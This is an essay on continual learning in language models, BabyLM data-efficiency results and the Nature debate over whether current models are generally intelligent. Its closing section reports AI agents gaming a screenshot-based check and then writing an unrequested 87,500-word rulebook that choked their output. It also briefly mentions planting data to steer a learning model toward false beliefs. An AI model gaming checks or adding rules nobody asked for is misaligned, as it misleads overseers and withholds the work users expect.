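In SEAL, a 2025 method from MIT, a model writes new training data based on a text and works out how best to learn from it, as MIT EECS's *Teaching large language models how to absorb new knowledge* explains. For example, it might list a passage's implications and then fine-tune on them. Reinforcement learning rewards the versions of the training data that lead to better answers. Lampinen and colleagues also had a model write rephrasings and conclusions before fine-tuning, but SEAL trains the model to write them better.

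The main difficulty comes when a model is updated repeatedly. In *Self-Consolidating Language Models*, Wang, Gupta and colleagues (2026) updated a model with about 7 billion weights on 100 SQuAD passages, one at a time. They asked the model about each passage right after that update, and about all the earlier passages again at the end.

Their own method, SCoL, teaches the model to choose which of its 28 layers to update, up to a maximum of ten, to store a passage. During training, the researchers try ten choices of layers for every passage. They score each choice by how well the updated model answers questions about the passage, minus a penalty for what it has forgotten.

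| Method | Correct straight after each passage | Correct after all 100 |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 28.2% | 28.2% |
| SEAL's procedure, repeated | 13.7% | 1.3% |
| Always updating the last ten layers | 28.8% | 20.1% |
| SCoL without the forgetting penalty | 34.3% | 14.6% |
| SCoL | 35.4% | 20.5% |

SCoL retained far more than SEAL, and the penalty clearly helped. But most of the improvement in retention doesn't require a model that chooses which layers to update, since always updating the last ten did almost as well.

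The first row is more worrying because the model did worse after studying the passages. Before any updates, it answered 28% of the questions correctly, presumably because it had learned about many of these subjects in pretraining. After 100 updates with the best method, it answered 20.5%.

Wang and colleagues had more success with long documents. They fed documents to the model in sections, wrote each section into the weights, then removed the text and asked a question. SCoL got 42.3% right, against 38.0% for the original model with the whole document in its context window. On longer documents the lead was smaller, with 37.0% right against 35.5%. The first group had only 40 documents and the second only 20, so these differences could be due to chance.

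### New domains, changed facts and experience

Storing Wikipedia passages is only one kind of learning. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (July 2026) compared eight methods on four kinds of change, mostly using Qwen3-8B.

Two of the methods don't change the weights. GEPA repeatedly rewrites the model's standing instructions, and ACE keeps a "playbook" of lessons. Four change the weights: ordinary fine-tuning; SDFT, which also pulls the model towards its own earlier answers; GRPO, which rewards correct answers; and SDPO, which trains the model to prefer its better answers to its worse ones. Cartridges compresses material into a small add-on, and In-place TTT changes the weights only temporarily.

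| What changed | What worked best | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The subject: using tools, then finance, then biology | SDFT finished at or above its starting level in all three | GEPA improved by almost 40% in finance, then lost nearly all of it |
| Facts in Wikipedia, month by month | GRPO learned some changes and kept the unchanged facts | SDFT learned little |
| The stock market, year by year | SDFT and Cartridges did best on future years | GRPO, GEPA and ACE got worse on future years |
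| An email account, through the agent's own actions | ACE and ordinary fine-tuning both helped | Nearly every ten-step task failed |

GEPA's collapse on new subjects may be less serious than it looks. Each subject required a different answer format, and an answer in the wrong format scored zero. A model whose instructions had changed to suit biology might still have been able to solve the finance questions.

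Changed facts most resemble the example of the Harrowick library moving its closing day to Thursday. A model has to replace one belief without altering related ones. In the main experiment, several methods seemed to fail badly at this. SDFT's score on facts that had *not* changed fell from about 0.30 to 0.15, where 1 is perfect. The paper calls this failure "catastrophic memorizing".

But many of the "changes" were only edits to formatting or wording. In an appendix, the researchers repeated the test after removing these and giving credit for partly correct answers. The damage to unchanged facts largely disappeared, but so did most of the learning. GRPO and SDPO reached about 0.22 on the last set of changed facts, where SDPO had started from 0.17, and most other methods stayed where they began. The paper lists the 50 test facts separately from the 500 training facts, and if the two sets don't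 overlap, we shouldn't expect training to help much. None of the eight methods was retrieval, the obvious way to handle a new closing day.

In the stock-market test, the model predicted whether a company's share price would rise or fall in the 30 days after its annual report. SDFT's accuracy on future years reached about 62%, compared with 50% for guessing. Each year had only 50 test reports, so the later figures are based on very few cases.

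The email tasks are the closest to learning on the job. An agent might have to create a label, rename it and apply it to a particular message, so each step depends on the last. With ACE's playbook, which is a set of notes drawn from the agent's own experience, a 32-billion-weight model's success rate on three-step tasks rose from 32.4% to 46.5%. Ordinary fine-tuning raised the smaller Qwen3-8B from zero to 40% on tasks of the same length, but the model was trained on a stronger model's successful attempts, not on its own experience.

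*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* concludes that continual learning isn't a single ability and warns against reading its results as a ranking of methods. Both points seem right, because a method that strongly preserves the model's earlier answers helps when the model is learning biology but gets in the way when a fact has changed.

### Why released models keep their weights fixed

No frontier model on general release is known to update its weights as people use it. In its October account of the sleep framework, Google Research still described deployed models as "largely static". Companies update a model by releasing a new one.

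Anthropic's *The components of agent memory* (2026) describes a process for Claude that is also called "dreaming", in which the agent reviews its records while idle and corrects its notes. The memories are in external files and the weights don't change, as 杨 (2026) reports in *Anthropic 揭秘 Claude 智能体记忆架构*. In one test, Claude kept walking in circles in a Pokémon game because it had noted the wrong location for a building. After "dreaming", it found the mistake in its original records, rewrote the note and got past that part of the game. This could help agents like those in FutureSim, which trusted their own mistaken notes.

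Behrouz and colleagues give cost and forgetting as the reasons for the usual practice. Pretraining a model again on a larger set of text would avoid the forgetting, but it is too expensive to do often.

Even if a model could learn without forgetting, storing new knowledge in its weights would still create risks of privacy loss and manipulation. If a reader at the library tells the agent about her illness and the agent records it in a note, an operator can delete the note. Nobody has a comparably reliable way to delete a fact that is spread over billions of weights, and if every customer shares those weights, the fact might come up in a stranger's conversation. A model that learns quickly from its users can also learn falsehoods from them, and *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* warns that people could plant data to steer such a model towards false or harmful beliefs.

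Testing would also become harder. A company can spend weeks checking a model before release because customers get the same model it checked. If the weights changed every night, test results might not hold the next day, and an update about library suppliers could weaken an unrelated safeguard. Giving each customer a small private set of extra weights would keep one customer's secrets out of another's answers, but the company would then have a different model to test for every customer.

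## Learning from as much text as a child hears: BabyLM

Language models are pretrained on far more language than anyone meets in a lifetime. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) cites research suggesting that children handle grammar much as adults do by the age of five, when they have heard about 50 million words. Companies rarely say how much text their frontier models train on, but *Learning to Learn a Language* (Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich, 2026) puts the figure for a modern language model at tens of trillions of tokens.

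Take 20 trillion tokens as an example. At Anthropic's rate of about 555,000 words per million tokens, that is roughly 11 trillion words, and

11,000,000,000,000 / 50,000,000 = 220,000

So the model reads about 220,000 words for each word the child has heard. Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich round this ratio up to a million to one. Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge*, give a much smaller ratio, between 1,000 and 10,000 to one. They assume the child hears up to 100 million words, and their figure dates from a 2023 challenge, when models trained on less text.

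### What the ratio leaves out

From its 11 trillion words, the model learns things a five-year-old doesn't know, such as how to explain remoteness of damage in contract law or write a program in Python. Much of the text is about subjects like these, so the ratio exaggerates how much more text a model needs than a child to learn what they both know.

It also leaves out most of the child's experience, because she sees and handles the things people talk about. But the quantity of sensory data probably doesn't explain why she learns so efficiently. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* estimates that more than 99% of the data reaching the brain is visual, and points out that people born blind are as capable as anyone else except where sight is directly relevant.

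What the child does with her experience may matter more. According to the researcher Laura Schulz in MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences' *What children can teach us about building better AI*, children choose what to look at, set their own problems and learn by asking people questions. A model in pretraining doesn't choose what it reads next. A child may also inherit expectations about what a language can be like, which would leave her less to work out from what she hears.

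### The rules of the challenge

The BabyLM challenge, which began in 2023, limits a model's training text to roughly the number of words a child hears. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Gul, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) sets out the 2026 rules. A model in the Strict track may train on up to 100 million words, and one in the Strict-Small track on up to 10 million. A new track divides 100 million words between English, Dutch and Chinese. Entrants may use another model to write text or give feedback, but that model's words count towards the limit.

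A model may read its text several times, up to a total of 1 billion words in the Strict track and 100 million in Strict-Small. Children hear some stories many times, but they don't hear everything ten times. A billion words is also 20 times what a five-year-old has heard. Bazin and colleagues consider the repetition an important and often overlooked weakness of the comparison with children.

The organisers supply a collection of text, but entrants can use their own instead. The supplied collection contains about 28 million words of conversation with children, 26 million from children's stories, 22 million from film subtitles, 15 million from Simple English Wikipedia and 8 million of other dialogue. Researchers disagree about what mixture would be realistic.

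The main test of grammar, BLiMP, has 67,000 pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical detail, such as "The books on the shelf are overdue" and "The books on the shelf is overdue". A model gets a pair right if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability. Other tests cover knowledge of the world, and two compare models with people. One checks whether people read more slowly at words the model gave a low probability, and the other checks whether the model learns words in roughly the order children do.

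### What the winners changed

The 2024 winner, GPT-BERT, learned both to predict the next token and to fill in hidden ones. In 2025, the entry that did best on the language tests in Strict-Small more often hid words that the model predicted poorly, to give it more practice on them. The winner in Strict used a related method called diffusion, which also trains a model to restore hidden text. In *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge*, Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025) report that changes to the training task or the model's design worked best.

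Progress has been uneven, however. The 2025 Strict winner averaged 58.4 on the language tests, below the 63.0 averaged by the best version of GPT-BERT, which the organisers had trained for comparison. The most popular idea was to control the order in which the model reads its text, but putting easy text before hard text, as parents and schools tend to do, has not consistently improved results.

Adding the interaction and pictures that children learn from has also had disappointing results. In one 2025 entry, a model wrote stories and received rewards based on a larger model's scores for coherence, readability and creativity. But no entry that learned through interaction beat the best text-only entries, and no entry that learned from pictures beat the organisers' own models. Gul and colleagues dropped the separate tracks for both in 2026. These results are only weak evidence that seeing and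 interacting with people don't help children learn, because few people entered those tracks and captioned photographs are a poor substitute for what a child sees and does with a parent.

### Grammar from ten million words

Bazin and colleagues report that GPT-BERT chose the grammatical sentence in 81% of BLiMP pairs after training on 10 million words, and 86% after 100 million. Individual people score close to 90%, and their pooled judgements reach 96%. Charpentier and colleagues found that some of the 2025 entries did about as well on BLiMP as a Llama model with 70 billion weights.

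A model learns a lot of grammar from its first 10 million words, and the next 90 million add only five points. *BLiMP-RO* (2026) found a similar pattern in Romanian, where accuracy rose roughly with the logarithm of the amount of text. Each doubling of the text adds about the same number of points, so each further point takes more text than the last.

The latest scores are a little lower. *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026) reports that the best English score on the leaderboard in May 2026 was 80.75%, from a model in the 100-million-word track. The most likely reason for the drop is that in 2025 the organisers limited how many times a model could go through its training text. Earlier winners had no such limit.

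Some grammar is harder to learn. To turn "The reader who is waiting is cross" into a question, you have to move the second "is" to the front. Moving the first gives "Is the reader who waiting is cross?" Linguists have long argued over how children avoid such mistakes when they hear so few relevant examples. On a test of constructions like this, a model trained on 10 million words scored 65%, where guessing would score 50%. It did barely better than chance on questions, and training on 50 million words didn't help.

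That is as much language as a five-year-old has heard, so the child has an advantage on these constructions even with equal data. Bazin and colleagues conclude that the BabyLM results don't refute the theory that children are born with constraints specific to language. The results don't prove the theory either, since a better model might succeed without such constraints.

### Facts need more text

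The table shows how models trained on 10 million words did on five of the 2026 tests. The figures for EWoK and COMPS come from four models in *Different Corpora, Different Skills?* (2026). For the other tests, *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports the ranges for ten leading Strict-Small entries in September.

| Test | What the model has to do | Guessing | Score |
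|---|---|---|---|
| BLiMP | Prefer the grammatical sentence | 50% | 67–73% |
| EWoK | Judge what is plausible in a given situation | 50% | 50–51% |
| COMPS | Apply a category's properties to a new member | 50% | 52% |
| Entity tracking | Say what is in a box after things have moved | 20% | 17–29% |
| GlobalPIQA | Choose the sensible way to do an everyday task | 37.5% | 36–41% |

Apart from grammar, the models have learned little that these tests can detect. In 2025, models trained on 100 million words also scored fairly close to chance on EWoK.

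One reason is that nearly every sentence shows how English verbs agree with their subjects, while very few mention that a dropped glass breaks. A child can learn that by dropping a glass, without being told. The near-chance scores may therefore depend as much on what the 10 million words contain as on how well the model learns from them.

The kind of text matters too. *Different Corpora, Different Skills?* compared models trained on equal amounts of BabyLM and Britannica text. The models trained on BabyLM text scored 7 to 8 points higher on BLiMP but 17 to 22 points lower on entity tracking. Models learn different parts of language from different texts, so we can't use a single word budget to determine how much data they need to learn language.

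The quickest way to teach a frontier model is to put examples in the prompt. Charpentier and colleagues had hoped to replace some of their fine-tuning tests with this method, but found that small models with this little training couldn't learn reliably from the examples. They cite earlier work in which the mechanisms for in-context learning developed only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training. A frontier model can learn the plural rule of an invented language from three nouns, but only after training on more text than a child will ever hear.

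### A model trained without any real language

Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich tried to give a model this ability before it read any real text. They trained it entirely on artificial languages, which are streams of symbols that follow hidden rules but have no words or meanings.

A computer program makes each language from a random network of 8 to 32 nodes. Each node holds a number between −1 and 1, which the program updates using a randomly chosen formula based on the numbers in a few other nodes, plus a little noise. Some nodes change at every step and others only every second, fourth or eighth step, or less often, which creates patterns over long distances. At each step, the program reads eight of the nodes as high or low, and the eight readings together make one of 256 symbols, the same number of values as a byte, the unit in which computers store text.

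The program generates a new language for every training sequence, so memorising one is no use for the next. The model has to work out the rules from the symbols it has seen so far. An ideal predictor would calculate

p(next byte | text so far) = Σ p(next byte | text so far, language) × p(language | text so far)

where the sum runs over all the languages the program could have made. As the text gets longer, one group of languages comes to explain it much better than the rest, and the predictions improve. Training on 150 billion symbols taught the model, which has about 300 million weights, to approximate this calculation.

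The researchers then fixed the weights and gave the model Wikipedia text in English, Chinese, Hindi, Arabic, Japanese and Korean. They measured its errors in bits per byte, the average of −log₂ p, where p is the probability the model gave to the byte that came next. A model that gave all 256 possible values equal probability would score 8. After a million bytes of context, the model scored between 0.9 and 2.4, depending on the language. Even at 2.4, it typically gave the right byte a probability of about 19%, compared with 0.4% for a blind guess.

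A million bytes is about 200,000 English words, roughly what a child hears in a week. If a model can improve this much from a week's worth of language, then much of the text needed for learning may go toward finding out what kinds of pattern to expect. Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich suggest that evolution has already given children this knowledge. On this view, the child's 50 million words aren't comparable to the model's 11 trillion, because the child starts with a hypothesis about language and the model starts with random weights.

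The experiment makes this explanation more plausible but doesn't establish it for children. The model learned to predict characters, which is much less than understanding a sentence, and its predictions were worse than those of ordinary language models. Simple statistics can also account for much of the fall from 8 bits. On computer source code, the model scored 1.54 bits per byte, while PPMd, a compression program with no training, scored 1.82. Although the model never trained on real language, the researchers chose its training settings by how well they transferred to real language.

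The model also compressed DNA, speech recordings and piano music better than ordinary compression programs did. So its head start seems to consist of general expectations about patterned sequences, rather than anything specific to nouns or verbs. A child's head start might be equally general, or it might include the inborn grammar that some linguists propose. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these possibilities. The head start also didn't help the model learn every task quickly. After 8,192 examples of comparing three-digit numbers, it chose the larger one only 68% of the time when they differed by about a fifteenth.

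### The chess master who took ten years

Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) accept in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* that models may learn less efficiently than children, but deny that this makes them less intelligent. They write that someone who takes ten years to become a chess master is "just as good a chess player" as someone who gets there in one. The philosopher Elisa Freschi quotes this argument in a comment on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*.

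This is surely right about chess. A captain choosing a team for a match should judge the two masters by how they play, not by how long they took to learn. The same goes for the breadth standard. Claude Fable 5.2 wouldn't know more answers on AA-Omniscience if it had learned what it knows from a tenth of the text.

Freschi objects that the gap between infants and models is too large to dismiss in this way. She thinks the easiest explanation is that a baby recognises a pattern while a language model learns through the sheer amount of data. BabyLM gives some reason to doubt her claim about models, since a model that reaches 81% on BLiMP from 10 million words has found many patterns in fairly little text. Her explanation fits the harder constructions better, because children succeed on them and more text hasn't helped models.

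Other critics say intelligence can't be separated from the speed of learning. "General intelligence means learning fast," according to *AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling*. Its example is AlphaStar, a program that plays the strategy game StarCraft II. People can start to beat AlphaStar by studying how it plays and finding its weaknesses. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, don't discuss the chess master, but they say that general intelligence has always meant flexible competence that carries over to new situations. By Chollet's definition, which measures efficiency, the one-year master is the more intelligent of the two.

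These critics have a point about the acquisition standard. If both masters took up Go tomorrow, most people would expect the one-year master to improve faster. Their equal strength at chess doesn't show who would learn Go faster, but the time each took to learn chess is some of the best evidence available.

But it is weaker evidence for a model, because pretraining and learning in context are different processes. *35 thoughts about AGI and 1 about GPT-5* lists several things that people learn from little experience, including how to drive a car and how to do a new job, and asks whether they all take the same skill. GPT-6 Astra presumably needed an enormous amount of text in pretraining, yet it could learn most levels of ARC-AGI-3 in fewer actions than people typically needed. Nobody could have predicted that from the size of its training data, so a critic who wants to show that a model is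 inflexible has to test how it learns once it has been trained.

The chess comparison also assumes that the slow learner can get ten years of practice. It can in chess, and in any subject that thousands of people have written about, but hardly anyone has written about the Harrowick library's closing day. A learner that needs a hundred documents to pick up a fact will never learn this one unless somebody writes more documents about it or puts an existing one in the learner's context window.

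## The argument in Nature that current models already have general intelligence

The chess-master comparison is one short reply in a commentary that Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks published in *Nature* in February 2026. The four, whose fields include philosophy, linguistics and computer science, concluded that "by reasonable standards" current language models are already generally intelligent. Their subject is intelligence, but much of their evidence is about what models know, and some of the objections they answer are about whether models know anything.

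The argument of Chen and colleagues has four premises:

1. People have general intelligence, and we credit one another with it on the basis of behaviour, without looking inside anyone's head.
2. No single test settles the matter, and a person can have general intelligence without being perfect, mastering every field or making great discoveries.
3. Evidence that is good enough for a person is good enough for a machine.
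4. Current models supply as much of this evidence as most people do, and often more.

So the best explanation of the models' behaviour is that they have general intelligence too.

Some scholars reject the first premise because they doubt that even people have general intelligence. Chen and colleagues call that view coherent but set it aside. The argument depends mostly on the third premise, which the more serious critics dispute.

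Chen and colleagues define general intelligence as enough breadth and depth of ability, meaning that a system does well in several domains, such as mathematics, language, science, practical reasoning and creative work. They compare systems with clear cases rather than setting an exact threshold. A person has general intelligence, for example, while a pocket calculator lacks it despite its superhuman arithmetic. Their list of domains doesn't include remembering what somebody said the day before.

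### Three tiers of evidence

Erika Johnson, writing for UC San Diego, explains that the commentary sorts the evidence into three tiers. The first tier, the Turing-test level, requires basic literacy and adequate conversation. In a test reported in 2025 by other researchers at the university, people judged GPT-4.5 to be human 73% of the time, more often than they judged the real humans to be. The expert tier requires gold-medal results in olympiads, doctoral-level problem solving in several fields, and competent practical and creative reasoning. The superhuman tier requires revolutionary scientific breakthroughs.

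Chen and colleagues judged that models had met the first two tiers. They don't require the third for general intelligence, since hardly any person meets it. Duraisamy (2026), in *Artificial [jagged/operational] General Intelligence is here*, agrees that nobody requires a physicist to make a Nobel-winning discovery before calling her intelligent.

Nine months later, there is a good candidate for the third tier. The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, states that all the non-trivial zeros of the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers, lie on a single line (Maier, 2026, *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*). If this is true, mathematicians have the best possible bound on how far the number of primes up to a given size can be from its expected value.

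On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis he had found with Claude. It consists of about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The next day, the Lean community certified that the code proves the hypothesis, according to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026). A week before the announcement, forecasters had expected a proof in about 2035.

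A proof of the Riemann Hypothesis is about as revolutionary as a single result in mathematics can be, though it is less clear how much credit belongs to the model. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Alpöge's account. Alpöge says he thought of combining two quite different ideas from a simplified "toy" setting and guided the work to the right situation for using them. After that, he writes, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

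One of Claude's contributions shows what he means. An existing argument by Stepanov settles a version of the hypothesis in which objects like polynomials replace whole numbers. It depends on multiplicity, the number of times over that a function is zero at a point, which differentiation can reveal. Whole numbers have no obvious counterpart to differentiation. Alpöge and Claude came to examine chains of theta lifts, operations that turn one kind of highly symmetric function into another. Each lift imitates multiplicity. For a sum over the primes up to X, Claude suggested a chain of length √X, or a thousand lifts when X is a million. Alpöge expected this line to make other mathematicians "fall out of their chairs".

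### Did the model only recombine what people had written?

Critics often call language models "stochastic parrots", meaning that they recombine patterns from their training text without understanding them and so must fail on truly new problems. A commenter on Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026) argued that models can interpolate between things people have written but can't extrapolate beyond them. The commenter said that a model might well produce a Beatles song in the style of Webern, but that there was no evidence that one could produce an original proof, and "no reason to expect it to appear". Another commenter replied that the distinction is hard to apply because a network's inputs have so many dimensions that nearly every new one lies outside the examples it trained on.

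Quattrociocchi and colleagues made a narrower version of the charge in their reply to the commentary. Models had by then solved some of the problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Quattrociocchi and colleagues argued that the models had done this by rapidly searching and recombining existing techniques, and that some of the problems were open only because they were obscure. There was good evidence for this at the time. A paper quoted on Leiter Reports noted that AI solutions to four Erdős problems had turned out to repeat published results, and its authors thought it highly plausible that people had also found the other solutions years before.

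Neither explanation accounts for Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis. It was the most famous open problem in mathematics, so Claude can't have recalled an existing proof. If combining known ideas to solve a 167-year-old problem is "only" recombination, then so is most of what mathematicians do, and the objection doesn't distinguish models from people.

Recall still mattered a great deal. Torres cites the number theorist Filippo Nuccio, who told *Quanta Magazine* that the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. On a first look, Terence Tao found that it used much of the Langlands program, a large network of conjectures and results linking number theory to other fields. Few people can hold all of that in mind. Claude's broad knowledge probably helped it find new steps, so the proof is evidence for both abilities but doesn't measure them separately.

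It is much weaker evidence that models keep what they learn. Alpöge's timeline runs from 6 October to 16 November, and over those weeks he could build up an understanding of the problem that he will bring to his next one. Unless Anthropic trained the model further in that time, Claude could carry information between sessions only through its context window, files or what Alpöge told it. Claude Fable 5.2's training data ended in June, so without web search it would probably answer that the problem is still open.

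### World models, mistakes and unwritten reasons

Another objection is that language models lack a world model, so they use words without knowing what the words are about. In a passage quoted on Daily Nous, Chen and colleagues reply that a system has a world model if it can work out how things would have gone in another situation. On this view, a system that knows the Harrowick library closes on Wednesdays should be able to work out whether a reader who came on Wednesday would have got in on Tuesday.

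The philosopher Ali Hasan objected that this conflicts with John Searle's Chinese room argument, which the commentary doesn't address. Searle imagined a man who doesn't understand Chinese but follows rules for manipulating its characters, and so produces answers that satisfy Chinese speakers. Anyone persuaded by Searle will think that correct predictions aren't enough.

For the question of knowledge, though, the behavioural definition has the advantage that researchers can test models against it, and models don't always pass. The open models that Lepori and colleagues tested built an internal map of a grid of words but mostly failed to use it for a new purpose. GPT-6 Astra did far better on ARC-AGI-3, where it had to predict the effects of its moves in unfamiliar games. So whether a language model has a usable model of some part of the world depends on both the language model and the part.

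Chen and colleagues respond to the objection that models hallucinate by saying that models do so less than they used to, and that people also confidently state false memories. Both points are true, but a commenter on Daily Nous replied that a philosophy professor can say more or less where her answers might be unreliable, while a language model's errors are unpredictable. Quattrociocchi and colleagues describe a study in which models and people rated the reliability of news sources. The two groups' final ratings often agreed, but when the evidence was thin, people tended to withhold judgement and models gave confident verdicts.

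The AA-Omniscience results suggest that this weakness varies between models and that companies can reduce it. Humans and models can both be overconfident. According to Mowshowitz, Claude put the chance of a Riemann proof within a 40-day window at 0.05% and called anything above 0.5% "badly miscalibrated", but the human forecasters were also off by years.

The legal philosopher Brian Leiter raised a different problem on his blog. Judges sometimes decide cases for reasons of policy or politics that they leave out of their written opinions. A model that learns law from those opinions therefore decides cases like a law student, who takes the stated reasons at face value. One commenter replied that this is ignorance, not a lack of intelligence. That reply defends Chen and colleagues' conclusion about intelligence, but ignorance still counts against a claim of general knowledge. Some of what experienced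 people know is seldom written down, and benchmarks built from published sources will rarely show that a model lacks it.

### Maudlin's look-up table

Tim Maudlin, a philosopher of physics, argues against inferring intelligence from behaviour. He imagines a table that lists every possible typed conversation with a suitable reply to each. A machine that just looked up the replies could handle any task that uses a keyboard, but nobody would call it intelligent, and only the people who wrote the table would deserve that description.

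No one could build such a table, because a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10,000²⁰ = 10⁸⁰ possible strings of twenty words, about the number of atoms in the observable universe. Maudlin considers this irrelevant because his point is conceptual. Once we accept that an unintelligent system could give all the right answers, it is an open question how large it must be. He thinks language models show that such a system can be much smaller than the universe.

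The table does show that intelligence can't consist of good behaviour. But Chen and colleagues need only the weaker claim that such behaviour is good evidence of intelligence. Unlike the table, a language model is far too small to contain a reply to every conversation, so it must work out most of its replies somehow. When Maudlin claims that models are the smaller unintelligent system, he assumes what he needs to show.

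Maudlin's second point is better. We infer intelligence in other people partly because we know they are people, with brains like ours and no hidden source of answers. A shopper can tell at a glance that an apple grew on a tree, but if she learned that someone had stocked the shop with convincing fakes, she would be right to stop trusting a glance. In the same way, Maudlin argues, knowing that engineers built a model from human text is relevant evidence, and taking it into account isn't a bias against machines. He would be more willing to attribute intelligence to a silicon-based alien, because it would presumably have evolved.

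This is a serious problem for the third premise. As with a vocabulary test, a top grade in chemistry is evidence that a person can learn, but not that a model can. What a test result predicts therefore depends on how the person or model acquired the ability to pass. That is less reason to dismiss a result when somebody has tested the ability in question directly, as the ARC Prize Foundation did by giving models new games.

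In *AI and the human mind*, a letter to *Nature*, Vannacci (2026) takes the point about origins further. Vannacci argues that we don't fully understand how the human mind produces behaviour, so intelligence is the only explanation we have for it. We have another explanation for what language models do, because engineers built them to predict tokens. Vannacci would accept a machine as intelligent only if its known mechanism couldn't fully account for what it did.

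Probably no machine could meet that condition, since every machine works by some mechanism. People might fail it too if neuroscientists fully explained the brain. "Token prediction" also describes only what pretraining rewards and what the model outputs, not the steps that produce the output. Bergen told Johnson that he and his colleagues in the field "do not understand why we were successful" in building such capable systems.

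Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, objects that engineers optimise models to produce language that looks thoughtful, so it is circular to treat that language as evidence of thought. In his view, we should say only that a model that passes the bar exam behaves as if it knows the law. He makes a partial exception for programming, because code either runs or doesn't, and a machine that behaves as if it can code is hard to distinguish from one that can. The same exception seems to apply to proofs in Lean. His objection is stronger for a legal opinion or advice to a lonely person, because it is easier in those cases to mistake a convincing answer for a correct one.

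### One set of facts and two verdicts

Several critics accuse Chen and colleagues of changing their definition of general intelligence partway through. Chen and colleagues begin with a common definition, that a generally intelligent system can do "almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do". They answer the objection that some of those tasks need a body by calling that requirement an anthropocentric bias, and point out that Stephen Hawking's physical limitations didn't diminish his intelligence. The philosopher Daniel Story found this puzzling, because the opening definition was itself about what humans can do. He wrote that a disembodied alien might be intelligent without being generally intelligent in that sense.

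The dispute over goals is similar. Chen and colleagues accept that models don't form their own goals, but compare them to the Oracle of Delphi, which answered only when asked. Will Conner, another commenter, thought this dismissed the problem far too quickly, because on a plausible view general intelligence includes carrying knowledge from one domain to another and forming new goals when circumstances change. Quattrociocchi and colleagues add that the commentary weakens AGI from its original meaning to success on benchmarks.

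Story's objection also applies to memory, which matters more here. Nearly every human can learn a new colleague's name and use it the next week. This cognitive task should count under the opening definition, but that definition requires only "almost all" such tasks, so failing one might not matter. A system could lack the ability entirely and still qualify under the later definition, which is based on breadth and depth across listed domains. Johnson reports that the commentary criticises industry leaders for demanding "instant learning", which is more than we ask of individual people. That criticism is fair, but remembering a name for a week is an ordinary requirement.

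This explains how the commentary and Hendrycks and colleagues' score of 57% for GPT-5 can rest on much the same facts. Both accept that the models of the time had wide knowledge, made things up and didn't learn permanently from their users. Chen and colleagues ask whether a system has enough ability to belong in the same class as people, so great strengths can outweigh a missing ability, such as storage. Hendrycks and colleagues require a system to match people on every ability, so a zero for storage rules it out.

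A historian who develops anterograde amnesia can no longer form lasting memories. She would not meet the battery's definition, even with full marks on everything else. Chen and colleagues could still call her generally intelligent, as her friends surely would. A commenter on Daily Nous compared language models to people with such deficits for this reason. The analogy supports the case that models are generally intelligent, but the historian, unlike a model, acquired her knowledge through the kind of learning she can no longer do.

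The choice between the two verdicts depends partly on definitions. *Turing cycles*, a blog post on the commentary, criticizes it for moving from "general intelligence" to "AGI", a term that many people use for something close to superintelligence. The post describes human-level intelligence as a tangle of related abilities, so the answer to the commentary's question is yes in one sense and no in another. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) finds that responses to a similar claim about GPT-4 split along the same lines as psychologists' long dispute over general intelligence in people.

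### Mollick's "almost"

Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, used Claude Fable 5.2 before its release and took a position between these two. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) defines AGI as an AI that can match most human experts in most of the intellectual work people do on computers. This excludes physical work, dealing with people and, as he says, most actual jobs. By this standard he judged the model "almost" AGI, or "jagged AGI", because it still falls well behind people in parts of many tasks.

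Mollick asked Fable to turn a tiny USB keyboard into a game console, for which he knew of no public instructions. It read the code of the two programs that control the keyboard, worked out how to light the keys and read the knob, and wrote six playable games at the first attempt. He also asked it to plan a business that should earn $20,000 a year. It screened 22 ideas and read public agendas from 201 local governments. Mollick said the plan would have impressed him if a team of MBA students had written it, but he stopped before finding out whether Fable could run the business.

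Mollick also asked Fable for a website recreating a notoriously hard literature course that W. H. Auden taught in 1941, with 6,000 pages of reading. He found no major errors in the scholarship, but the first version was joyless and the second was a children's game. Fable also wrote confident readings of poems without considering what Auden had said about them. It fixed each problem within minutes once Mollick pointed it out, but didn't find any of them on its own. These are failures of taste and judgement more than of knowledge, and Mollick wasn't always sure whether the model or his own instructions were at fault.

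The most revealing case for learning on the job is a project in which teams of Fable agents built 3D worlds, described in 新智元's *沃顿教授一句“打磨”，Claude反手给自己写了8.7万词规章* (2026), a Chinese account of the essay. After the agents had built 328 worlds of uneven quality, Mollick told them to stop building new ones and polish those they had. They treated this as a contest in which a new version had to beat the old one on 12 screenshots, and soon began improving only what the screenshots showed. The lead agent wrote rules banning this. The agents added another rule for every later problem and never removed one. Twelve days later, the rulebook, which nobody had asked for, had 204 sections and 87,500 words, and the output of new worlds had fallen from hundreds a day to about ten.

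The agents could learn from experience only by adding to their notes. The whole rulebook would have filled about a sixth of a context window the size of Fable 5.1's. Each rule responded to a real mistake, but no agent asked whether the rules as a whole still helped make better worlds. Mollick had to notice the problem himself and set up a separate team of Fable agents to review the process. After that, output rose above 30 worlds a day. He remarked that if creating a bureaucracy ruled out general intelligence, many people would lack it too.
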